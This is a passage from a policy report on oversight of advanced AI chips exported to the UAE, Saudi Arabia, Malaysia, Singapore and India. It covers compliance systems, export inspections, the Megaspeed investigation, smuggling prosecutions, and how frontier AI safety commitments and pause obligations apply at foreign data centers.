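60,400 × 5,000 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 7,500 GB300s

The two batches total about 410 million TPP. Two months later, Washington approved 1.4 billion TPP for G42, more than three times what it had allowed the American company that spent two years building a compliance system with G42. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because G42's approval had its own security terms, but the public knows even less about those.

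Since July 2026 Microsoft hasn't needed a license for advanced chips in the UAE. The conditions on its earlier licenses should still apply to the chips that arrived under them, but not to chips that arrive without a license. Those newer chips are subject to the general export rules, but the most detailed security commitments covering them may be in the private agreement with G42. BIS could also take Microsoft off the list of approved recipients, though that would be a drastic response to something like a late report.

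Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties in Congress while drafting the agreement, changed it to reflect their suggestions, and built a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards. This is a serious effort, and a company on site every day can learn things that a visiting official can't. The agreement is probably weakest for clusters that Microsoft has no part in, such as Stargate UAE.

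### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). After the Commerce Department approved chip exports to the company in November 2025, G42 said that the RTE would govern the chips' use, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. TradeArabia's version of the same release describes the system as "approved" under the guidelines of the department and BIS.

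G42 says the RTE has limits on physical and electronic access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and measures to keep regulated machines separate. It says these controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US agencies use for their own systems. This is a weaker claim than saying the controls have passed an assessment against the catalogue.

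The more ambitious parts are plans. In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a further framework, which would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It also intends to track use cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That would be a considerable advance, since producing usage figures that an outsider can trust is still a research problem. The announcement gives no date for either part. According to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, said the approach, which G42 had not yet built, could be "unprecedented".

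Much of this remains unconfirmed by anyone outside the company. The Commerce Department's statement on the November 2025 approval mentions security and reporting requirements but not the RTE by name. G42 says it developed the system under the guidance of both governments, so American officials may well have examined it closely, but neither they nor G42 has published an assessment. It's also unclear who may read the records. G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean BIS can open the logs whenever it likes, or that G42 will hold regular meetings and decide what to share.

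How much an outside audit would help depends on its type. American accountants issue two types of SOC 2 report on cloud providers. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months or more. For the RTE, a Type 1 auditor would check that G42 has a sensible process for screening staff, while a Type 2 auditor would also pick a sample of people who had entered the halls that year and check that G42 had screened each of them. Even a good Type 2 report would cover only the controls in its scope. If nobody had asked the auditor to look at who ultimately owns the tenants, BIS would learn nothing about Chinese customers from a clean report.

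### Inspections by governments

BIS's own form of audit is the end-use check, a visit by US officials to confirm that exported goods are where and with whom they should be. In a pre-license check, officials visit a buyer before BIS decides on an application, to see whether the company exists and could plausibly use what it has ordered. In a post-shipment verification, they visit after delivery to look for the goods.

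Export control officers, who are BIS officials posted to American embassies and consulates, conduct many of these end-use checks. One is based in the UAE, and each may cover several countries. Other officials fly in from the United States. The visits depend on the host state's cooperation and the company's consent. Under a 2022 policy, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts the company's access to American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

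BIS has few people for inspections. Through 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad and completed somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks in most years. Both figures may have risen since. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, including machine tools, sensors and aircraft parts. Visiting each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centers every three months would take 220 checks a year, about a fifth of BIS's usual total through 2024.

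An inspector doesn't have to count every chip on each visit. With a list of serial numbers, the inspector can choose some at random and ask to see those. If a share *m* of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 350 of G42's 35,000 approved GB300s (1%) were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 35 were missing, the inspector would need to sample about 3,000 for the same probability. So one official could probably detect a large diversion from a site within a few days, as long as the official chooses the sample and the list comes from the manufacturer.

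In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end-user program to data centers to secure agreement to inspections in advance. An operator could apply once and then receive chips without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to disclose its customers and security arrangements, send regular reports and accept visits by US officials. Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule adapted the program into its own authorizations for approved operators.

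The UAE's list of approved recipients gives companies a similar benefit. The terms BIS published with it mostly cover who may receive chips and until when, so any duty to admit inspectors must come from private agreements or older licenses. This seems a missed opportunity, because buyers are most willing to agree to inspections while they are still waiting for permission.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, rented local data center space, is the best available test of these methods. By late 2026, its chip supplier had cut it off and officials from three countries had looked into it. US authorities suspect it of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful technology to China. Megaspeed denies this and says it complies with US export controls. As of early December 2026, no court or agency had found that it diverted any chips.

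The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and American officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments confirmed the investigation publicly only on November 16, 2026, after reports of a relationship between the chief executives of Nvidia and Megaspeed drew press attention to the case.

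Several claims about the company have been circulating together, and their standing differs:

| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | US authorities suspect it | Under criminal investigation; Megaspeed denies it |
| There is a "significant risk" that it is, or will become, involved in diversion | BIS, in putting it on the Entity List | A formal decision, which doesn't depend on proof that diversion took place |
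| Inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violation | Megaspeed | The ministry denies that it cleared the company |
| Commerce's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened | The New York Times | The two departments say that Justice took over the lead |
| Its former chief executive was involved in false declarations about servers | Singapore police suspected it | Police found insufficient evidence |
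| Two other Singapore companies acquired 917 servers that were proceeds of fraud | Singapore police | Charges before the court; Megaspeed isn't a defendant |

#### What the inspections established

Megaspeed's statement that three inspections found no violation could be true and still be weak evidence that it complied. Malaysia's trade ministry described its visits as routine and warned companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). An official on a routine visit who isn't looking for particular chips will usually find no violation. Nvidia stopped selling to the company, whatever it saw, and the BIS visit came just before the case became criminal.

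The June 2025 visit also shows that what officials can verify depends on where they go. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes it as a voluntary post-shipment verification on June 24, with the chief executive present. Singapore police interviewed her the same day, so the visit was presumably in Singapore. But the servers the police were trying to trace had gone through Singapore to Malaysia. If the American officials saw only an office, they could check invoices and ask questions but couldn't match a serial number to a machine.

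The ministry also says that Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from the visit. Washington had been investigating the company since 2024 and Singapore since February 2025. For about four months, then, two governments on good terms were both investigating Megaspeed, and at least one didn't know about the other's investigation.

The Singapore police were investigating whether anyone had lied about the servers' destination. They needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to, especially from Supermicro, the American server maker, which they say cooperated only to a limited extent. They raised this with US authorities on July 7, 2025, and repeatedly with the Justice Department and the FBI from September. By November 12, 2026, sixteen months after the first request, Singapore had still received little. This is Singapore's account, and American prosecutors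 may have wanted to protect their own case. But Supermicro held the records, and American authorities could compel it to produce them.

In February 2026 the police concluded they lacked the evidence to show that the former chief executive had committed an offense over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in the country since it began.

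#### How quickly anyone acted

Nvidia acted first, within about a month of the Commerce Department's request for records. A supplier can act that quickly because it doesn't need proof to turn down a customer. But Nvidia's list covers only its own sales, and its chips also reach buyers through server makers and resellers.

BIS added the group to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, seventeen months after the visit. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's ground for the listing, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, makes these decisions, and it can establish a risk much more easily than a crime. BIS could therefore presumably have acted earlier, unless it learned something important in the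 meantime or held back for the criminal case.

The delay is now part of a political dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the department's inquiry stopped after Nvidia's lawyer got involved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was sending Nvidia technology to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify about it to the Senate. Commerce says the Justice Department took over, which would also explain why Commerce did less after June 2025. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. If the Times is right, the case is an example of a low *a*, the chance that someone acts on what an inspection or a tip turns up.

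Malaysia's inquiry is the newest. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported from parliament on November 19 that customs and enforcement agencies would help to examine past shipments. The agencies have no import permits, so they have to start from customs declarations. Giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offense in Malaysia, so someone can at least be held to those declarations.

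On November 24, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's investigation would continue and was focusing on Singapore law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

#### The 917 servers

Singapore police brought separate charges on November 13, in the same week as the Megaspeed case and from the same wider inquiry into server sales. They charged two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, and a businessman who held senior posts at both. The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and the police allege that they had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. The businessman faces 41 counts, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two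 Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that he and the two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

The alleged fraud concerned an ordinary security term, which requires server buyers to tell the supplier who the end user will be. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) alleges that three people connected with the Aperia group conspired to mislead Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by naming one of the group's own companies as the end user. In Singapore the lie itself is the crime, so prosecutors don't have to prove where the servers ended up.

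This case supports requiring end-user statements. Singapore has charged five people and six companies in this inquiry without enforcing any American rule, because the suppliers had asked for an end-user statement and the buyers had given one. Prosecutors would have had much less to work with if the suppliers had never asked. But the inquiry began only after an anonymous tip, since a false statement looks the same as a true one until somebody checks it. The charges remain allegations, and AsiaOne reports only that the servers were said to carry Nvidia chips.

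### What an inventory can show

By November 13, Megaspeed had announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If an auditor checks serial numbers against a complete list of the chips Megaspeed received and finds every one, that would be strong evidence against the allegation that chips went to China and stayed there. Missing chips would need an explanation, though not necessarily a criminal one, because companies also sell, return and scrap equipment.

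Checking Megaspeed's chips requires an accurate list as well as an accurate count. If the list comes from Megaspeed's own books, the check won't reveal that a chip the company never recorded is missing. Nvidia has records of which chips it sold, and server makers such as Supermicro have records of which ones they put into which machines. Singapore's police had been asking for much the same kind of records since July 2025. An auditor hired by Megaspeed could ask for them too, but couldn't force the companies to provide them, and Megaspeed would normally decide how much of the report to publish.

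An inventory also covers only a single day, so it can't show where a chip was six months earlier unless the auditor can compare it with older counts or location records.

Above all, a physical inspection can't show who used the chips. If Speedmatrix ran its chips for Alibaba, as the New York Times reported, an auditor could still find every chip in its rack with the right serial number. To identify the user, the auditor would need the rental contracts and the payment and login records. Even a clear finding that Alibaba was the user wouldn't by itself prove a breach, because US rules mostly didn't restrict such rentals before November 2026.

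A chip buyer's security terms should give auditors access to both the hardware and the customer records, ideally from the start. The inventories that the Chip Security Act would accept are enough to check where chips are, but BIS can't enforce the remote-access rule without the customer records.

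## Frontier safety commitments under different legal regimes

Counting chips and checking customers can't reveal the danger that frontier safety commitments address. The customer might be a reputable American company whose new model turns out to be good at helping people build biological weapons. If the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the company's promise to test for such abilities, and to stop if necessary, may or may not be binding, depending on what the underlying rule applies to.

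### Company, market or site

| Rule | What it attaches to | Does it cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi? | What it can do about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own framework | The developer | Yes | The lab can stop itself |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, above a certain size | Yes, if California can reach the company | California can penalize a lab that breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if the model has a link to New York | If the lab releases it there | Similar to SB 53, from January 2027 |
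| EU AI Act | The European market | If the developer offers it in the EU | The Commission can take the model off the EU market |
| US export rules | The chip and who uses it | Yes | They restrict users and include no test of the model |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models.

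California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to comply with their own safety frameworks. It doesn't order anyone to halt a dangerous model, but a lab that has written a halt into its framework has a legal duty to carry it out. The law defines a developer by who trains the model, so renting chips abroad doesn't end the duty. California can easily enforce it against OpenAI, which is in San Francisco. Enforcement would be much harder against an Emirati developer with no business in California, even if its model and revenue were large enough to meet the law's thresholds.

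A legal duty to follow one's own safety framework covers only the commitments in that framework. Of the twelve published policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's covered only deployment. Both companies are partners of Humain, so this gap could matter in Saudi Arabia. If either found a dangerous capability during a training run there, its policy, as METR read it, would require it to hold back the finished model but not to stop the run.

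All twelve companies also say how they will update their policies. SB 53 gives a large developer that makes a material change 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A lab facing an expensive pause could therefore loosen its rule and explain why, which would be embarrassing but probably legal.

Unlike California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act has a territorial provision. As the legislature passed it in 2025, the act applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. That version also barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The Trump administration has pushed to override state AI laws, which would remove this legal backing for the labs' safety commitments.

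#### The European market

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company or its chips are. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. A lab that trains in Abu Dhabi and sells in Paris must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the notice may be due well before training ends.

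The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has the clearest halting rule of these texts. Signatories promise to proceed with development, release or use only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable. The promise covers training, including outside Europe. But signatories set their own risk tiers, and the Commission's strongest remedy is to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall its model. That would hurt a lab with European customers, but the computers in Abu Dhabi could keep running.

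European rules don't cover a model that an Emirati company trains for Emirati ministries and never offers in Europe. This is probably their largest gap in the Gulf, since Humain and G42 both present their computing power as a national asset.

#### Rules for the site

Few rules place frontier safety duties on data center operators, and the best example never became law. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might train a covered model and to be able to quickly shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run such models. An operator in the Gulf with that duty would have had an active role in a pause.

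Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would let a foreign country's law govern data in designated Saudi data centers, usually under an agreement with that country. The draft covers who can demand access to data, not dangerous models. But it shows that a host state may be willing to let foreign law apply in a data center on its territory, as a safety agreement would require.

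Now that the control on storing model weights is gone, chip export rules are the American rules that apply most directly to an overseas data center, but they include no safety requirements. An American lab can have chips shipped to Malaysia without a license because its headquarters is in the United States, whether or not it has ever tested a model for safety.

### The Gulf and Asian signers

Five of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments are from the Gulf or Asia, according to the list by country in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*:

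- G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the UAE;
- Naver and Samsung Electronics, from South Korea;
- Zhipu.ai, from China.

None of the sixteen original signatories is from Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia or Singapore. The Singaporean government backed a related declaration by states, according to Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024). METR counts four more companies that have since joined the commitments.

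Signers promised to publish a safety framework, which is easy to check. By METR's count, G42 and Naver had done so by December 2025, and the Technology Innovation Institute, Samsung and Zhipu.ai had not. The Technology Innovation Institute matters most here because it develops the Falcon models in the UAE, a host state. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell when it would halt a model or whether it has already passed the point where it should have done so.

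#### What G42 promises

G42's framework is the only one in METR's comparison from a company in the five host states. G42 wrote it with METR and the French nonprofit SaferAI, so METR isn't a neutral judge of it. The framework covers two dangerous abilities, helping with biological weapons and automating cyberattacks, and lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions.

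If a model crosses a threshold, G42 must apply stronger safeguards from two separate scales:

| Level | Against misuse of the deployed model | Against theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | None needed; G42 could publish the model openly |
| 2 | Live monitoring and filtering of prompts | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing and release in phases | Encryption, with several people needed to authorize access |
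| 4 | Maximum safeguards | Maximum security |

Falling short on each scale has a different consequence. If G42 can't reach the required level against misuse, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't reach the required level against theft, then "further capabilities development of the model must be paused", in METR's quotation. So G42 could keep training a model that it couldn't safely release, as long as it could protect the weights. This is defensible, since the main danger from an unreleased model is that someone steals it. But the pause then depends on the facility's security, which G42 assesses itself.

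G42 also promises to try hard to draw out a model's full abilities, with methods such as fine-tuning, and may test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages. The language provision is useful for a host-state developer because an evaluation in English could miss what a model will do for an Arabic speaker.

A governance board oversees these commitments. G42 names four members, all company employees, who are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. G42 also promises annual external reviews and a transparency report. Outsiders can check the report most easily, since they can see whether it is published each year.

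G42's safety framework covers its own models. G42's published summary does not extend the framework to models that tenants train on G42's machines, so the safety commitment that applies to OpenAI's models at Stargate UAE is OpenAI's own.

### What the host states require

None of the five host states appears to have a law in force that requires developers to test frontier models or to halt dangerous ones. Each has some binding law that applies to AI, mostly on personal data and harmful content, and relies on voluntary guidance for the rest. The last three columns cover international texts from autumn 2026.

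| Host state | AI guidance (voluntary) | Binding law that touches AI | September call for control | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | National AI charter, 2024 | Data protection, including rules on autonomous systems in Dubai's financial zone | Signed | No | Signed |
| Saudi Arabia | AI ethics principles | Data protection | No | No | No |
| India | Governance guidelines, 2025 | Data protection and labels on AI-generated media | No | No | Signed |
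| Malaysia | Governance and ethics guidelines, 2024 | Data protection | No | No | No |
| Singapore | Frameworks for generative AI and AI agents | Data protection and a ban on some election deepfakes | Signed | No | Signed |

Malaysia may be the first of the five to change its law, since its digital ministry has been preparing an AI governance bill. The bill might not cover frontier models, though, if the final text is written mainly for banks, hospitals and deepfakes. Singapore has the most technical capacity of the five, with its own testing tools and safety institute, but it has chosen to keep testing voluntary for developers.

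Malaysia may have good reasons for lacking binding rules. It has few frontier developers to regulate, and a small state that imposed strict testing on American tenants might lose them to a neighbor. But only the host state can force entry to the site, so if it has no safety rules, nobody enforces any there.

#### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting held by President Emmanuel Macron. None of the five host states signed, and Bahrain is the only Gulf signatory listed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies but says the statement remains open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

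OpenAI and Microsoft signed Macron's Paris Call, so two of the main American companies in the UAE and India have made promises that their host countries haven't. In Bahrain, the government signed, but Amazon, which has a data center there, didn't. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States also didn't sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

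Developers who signed committed to mechanisms for shutting down "model operations within their control, including during training and internal use". Many safety texts leave out training. On rented machines, though, the lab controls only its own jobs and accounts, while the operator controls the power supply, the hardware and everyone else's jobs. A lab could therefore fully meet this commitment without affecting what else runs in the same data hall.

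Signers also agreed to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognized. For a model trained in Abu Dhabi by a Californian company, it isn't clear which country's authorities this means. If it means the UAE's, there may be no standard to comply with. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks force, and the Call sets no common risk limits. The official French and Dutch versions include verification among the urgent priorities, but the official Canadian version doesn't.

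The UAE and Singapore, both host states, were among twenty countries whose ministers and leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) in September. It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and asks UN members to explore an institution that would convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Signing it doesn't commit a country to pass a law, but the UAE has now publicly asked companies to accept mandatory tests, so it would be awkward for it to refuse if a partner proposed one for Stargate UAE.

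A week after the Paris meeting, the UAE, India and Singapore joined the United States and six other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which deals with security. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes efforts against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology, and *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) places the declaration in the context of competition with China. The UAE also joined a declaration in Paris on protecting children from AI (*UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, The National, 2026).

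So far, the host states have been most willing to sign texts that help them keep receiving chips or that concern harms to their own citizens. This may only reflect which states were invited to sign which texts, and the Paris Call is still open to new signatories.

### One cluster with three owners

Suppose an operator in Abu Dhabi owns 30,000 GB300s and rents them all to an American lab for five years. The lab pays whether it uses them or not, and the operator may resell any hours the lab leaves idle. An Emirati developer buys those spare hours to train Arabic models. A sovereign fund owns 60% of the operator and 5% of the lab.

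Each party has duties, but few of them concern dangerous models:

| Who owes the duty | To whom | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | California | Follow its own published framework | SB 53 |
| The lab | The European Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU AI Act, because it sells in Europe |
| The lab | The operator | Pay for 30,000 chips | Rental contract |
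| The operator | The lab | Keep the machines running and the lab's files private | Rental contract |
| The operator | BIS and the chip seller | Keep barred users out | Export approval and sales contract |
| The local developer | The operator | Pay, and say truthfully who its users are | Rental contract |

The fund has the ordinary rights of a shareholder and no safety duty to anyone.

Halfway through a training run, the lab's tests show that the model has crossed the lab's threshold for cyberattacks. The lab's framework requires it to halt the run because it doesn't yet have the necessary safeguards. The lab controls its own jobs, so it can stop the run from San Francisco without the consent of the operator, the fund or the UAE. Continuing would breach SB 53, just as it would if the run were in Texas.

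However, California would be less likely to find out. SB 53 protects certain employees of the developer who report dangers, but the operator's staff in Abu Dhabi work for a different employer under Emirati law. They also may not know what the lab is training.

Then the bill arrives. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, a 90-day pause costs

30,000 × $3 × 24 × 90 ≈ $194 million

A lab that still owes rent on its chips during a safety pause can reduce the loss by using them to serve its existing models. If it can't use them all, the operator may resell the idle hours and be paid twice for them. The fund might therefore welcome the pause, since it is the operator's main owner and only a small shareholder in the lab. The lab bears the whole cost of keeping its promise. A contract that suspended the rent during a safety pause would move the cost to the operator, and the fund would then have a reason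 to argue that the danger was exaggerated.

The idle chips are the larger problem. At 16 bits, a GB300 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a real run might reach a third of that. With all 30,000 chips, the local developer could reach the SB 53 threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3) = 4 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 46 days

A 90-day pause by the lab would free enough computing power for a competitor to train a model of the size that California regulates, with more than a month to spare. If the competitor had a framework like G42's, it would test the model and might have to pause too. If it had none, no public rule would require it to test the model unless it sold in Europe or California had jurisdiction over it.

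The local developer could also build its model by fine-tuning an earlier one licensed from the lab. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A smaller modification could still add a dangerous ability, and responsibility under the EU AI Act would then mostly stay with the lab, even though it had no part in the change.

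Finally, the unfinished model is still on disks in Abu Dhabi. A pause achieves little if someone can copy the weights and continue training elsewhere, so a sensible lab would remove them or encrypt them with keys it holds itself. In this case, securing the weights is the part of the lab's promise that depends most on the site.

A lab that moves its training abroad must therefore still keep its promise to pause, and is still able to. But the pause protects the world less, because the lab has promised only to stop training its own model, and others who are allowed to use the chips can keep using them. The same could happen in Texas, but the next tenant there would more often be a company subject to SB 53.

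### Whether American-run computing power carries American safety standards

Supporters of the Gulf deals often argue that American infrastructure brings American norms with it. Chavez thinks the deals could let Washington influence international AI rules by building safeguards and accountability into the infrastructure, but only with effective governance and sustained American leverage. Without them, the technology could be American in name only.

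There is some support for this:

- An American cloud company that runs its own servers abroad can cut off a customer who misuses a model, whatever the host state's law provides.
- An American lab's framework, and the state laws behind it, apply to what it trains abroad.
- G42 adopted a framework with the same kinds of thresholds as the American labs, after Microsoft invested in it.

G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month after the Microsoft deal, which fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The Technology Innovation Institute, which isn't a party to that deal, signed the same day as G42, as did companies from South Korea and China. The summit itself may have been the main influence.

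The United States has hardly any safety standard for compute partnerships to carry abroad. No federal law seems to require a frontier developer to test or halt a model. California and New York mostly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them, and the United States hasn't joined the Paris Call. The federal government does require foreign data centers to meet security rules, which keep out Chinese users but don't prevent an unsafe American model from running there.

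Whether an American lab's safety commitments apply at a foreign site also depends on who runs the machines. Microsoft's agreement with G42 includes a joint compliance committee that should meet every quarter, but according to Chavez it appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers, so G42's projects on other technology seem to fall outside it. Saudi officials described the Nvidia-equipped sites that Humain was to run as a sovereign asset for training national models. American export rules apply to the chips at such a site, but no American lab's safety framework does. It is reasonable to claim that American labs' commitments apply in a data center that Microsoft or Google runs, doubtful where an American lab rents part of the capacity, and wrong where Americans only sold the hardware.

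#### The missing clause

None of the deals covered so far has a published clause that makes access to the chips conditional on testing or halting a dangerous model. The closest is the promise on "responsible AI" in Microsoft's agreement with G42, but the text of that agreement remains secret. When Chavez surveyed the Gulf deals in October 2025, Stargate UAE had no comparable agreement, and neither of the Humain deals had a disclosed security or safety framework. The chip approvals that followed and the public accounts of the Google and Tata projects in India don't mention a safety framework either.

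Private contracts may contain more than has been made public. OpenAI in particular has reason to want the right to stop a run without penalty. But a secret clause would do little for the governments and the public that frontier commitments are meant to protect, because they couldn't tell when someone had ignored it.

A useful clause would have to cover chips left idle by a safety pause. It could let the tenant suspend its rent during the pause, and bar the operator from giving the chips to any training run above a stated size unless the run's developer had passed comparable tests. A Gulf developer would object that an American competitor could then reserve the chips by declaring an emergency, and the objection is fair if the lab alone judges whether its pause is justified. An outside evaluator accepted by both sides could make that judgment instead. The UAE endorsed independent evaluation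 in September, so it would have some difficulty rejecting this in principle.

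## What follows a breach

A developer that broke a safety commitment at a foreign site would probably not lose any chips, because the sanctions available to the United States apply only to breaches of security terms.

| Sanction | Whom it reaches | Record on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, revoking or not renewing approval | Buyers who need approval | Long delays before sales to the Gulf; no known withdrawal over a breach |
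| Civil fine | Companies with assets the US can reach | The largest recent fines were for chipmaking tools and design software |
| Prosecution | People the US can arrest | Several guilty pleas since 2025 and at least one prison sentence |
| Entity List | Named foreign companies | 13 Chinese chip companies in 2023, Megaspeed's group in 2026 |
| Denial order, which cuts off chips, parts, software and support | Named companies or people | No known case against an AI data center |

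BIS has used refusal mostly to bargain before a sale. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to make good on its investment pledges. G42, which had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain, which had announced 600,000 over three years, each got approval for 35,000 in all. So Washington can hold chips back, but outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was about security and how much was about money.

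The Entity List restricts companies by name, which limits its reach. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, so chip factories needed a license to supply them, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 but has allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

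A denial order is the harshest of the five. The nearest precedent is ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE after it lied about how it had disciplined staff involved in earlier violations. Within four weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened during trade talks with China, and by July ZTE was buying American parts again in return for a $1 billion fine and $400 million in escrow.

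BIS also forbids anyone to sell, finance or service an item if they know that someone has exported it illegally. A repair company that knowingly fixes a smuggled server therefore commits its own violation.

### The smuggling cases

Three American prosecutions give the best public figures on diversion.

| Case | Quantity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, a Texas company | At least $160 million of chips, exported or attempted | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
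| Servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | One of three defendants has pleaded guilty |
| Greg Lui, owner of a California technology company | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested in October 2026, charges pending |

Alan Hao Hsu, who owned Hao Global, admitted to smuggling chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice. CyberScoop found in the court papers that the shipments totaled more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips. The chips averaged about $23,000 each and together had about 110 million TPP, nine times the amount of rented computing power that now requires a license.

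The server case is much larger. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the Department of Justice alleges that three people had a company in Southeast Asia order servers in its own name and send them on to China. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder; Ting-Wei Sun, a broker; and a manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office. The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

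Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. The company isn't a defendant and said the indictment had no impact on its business.

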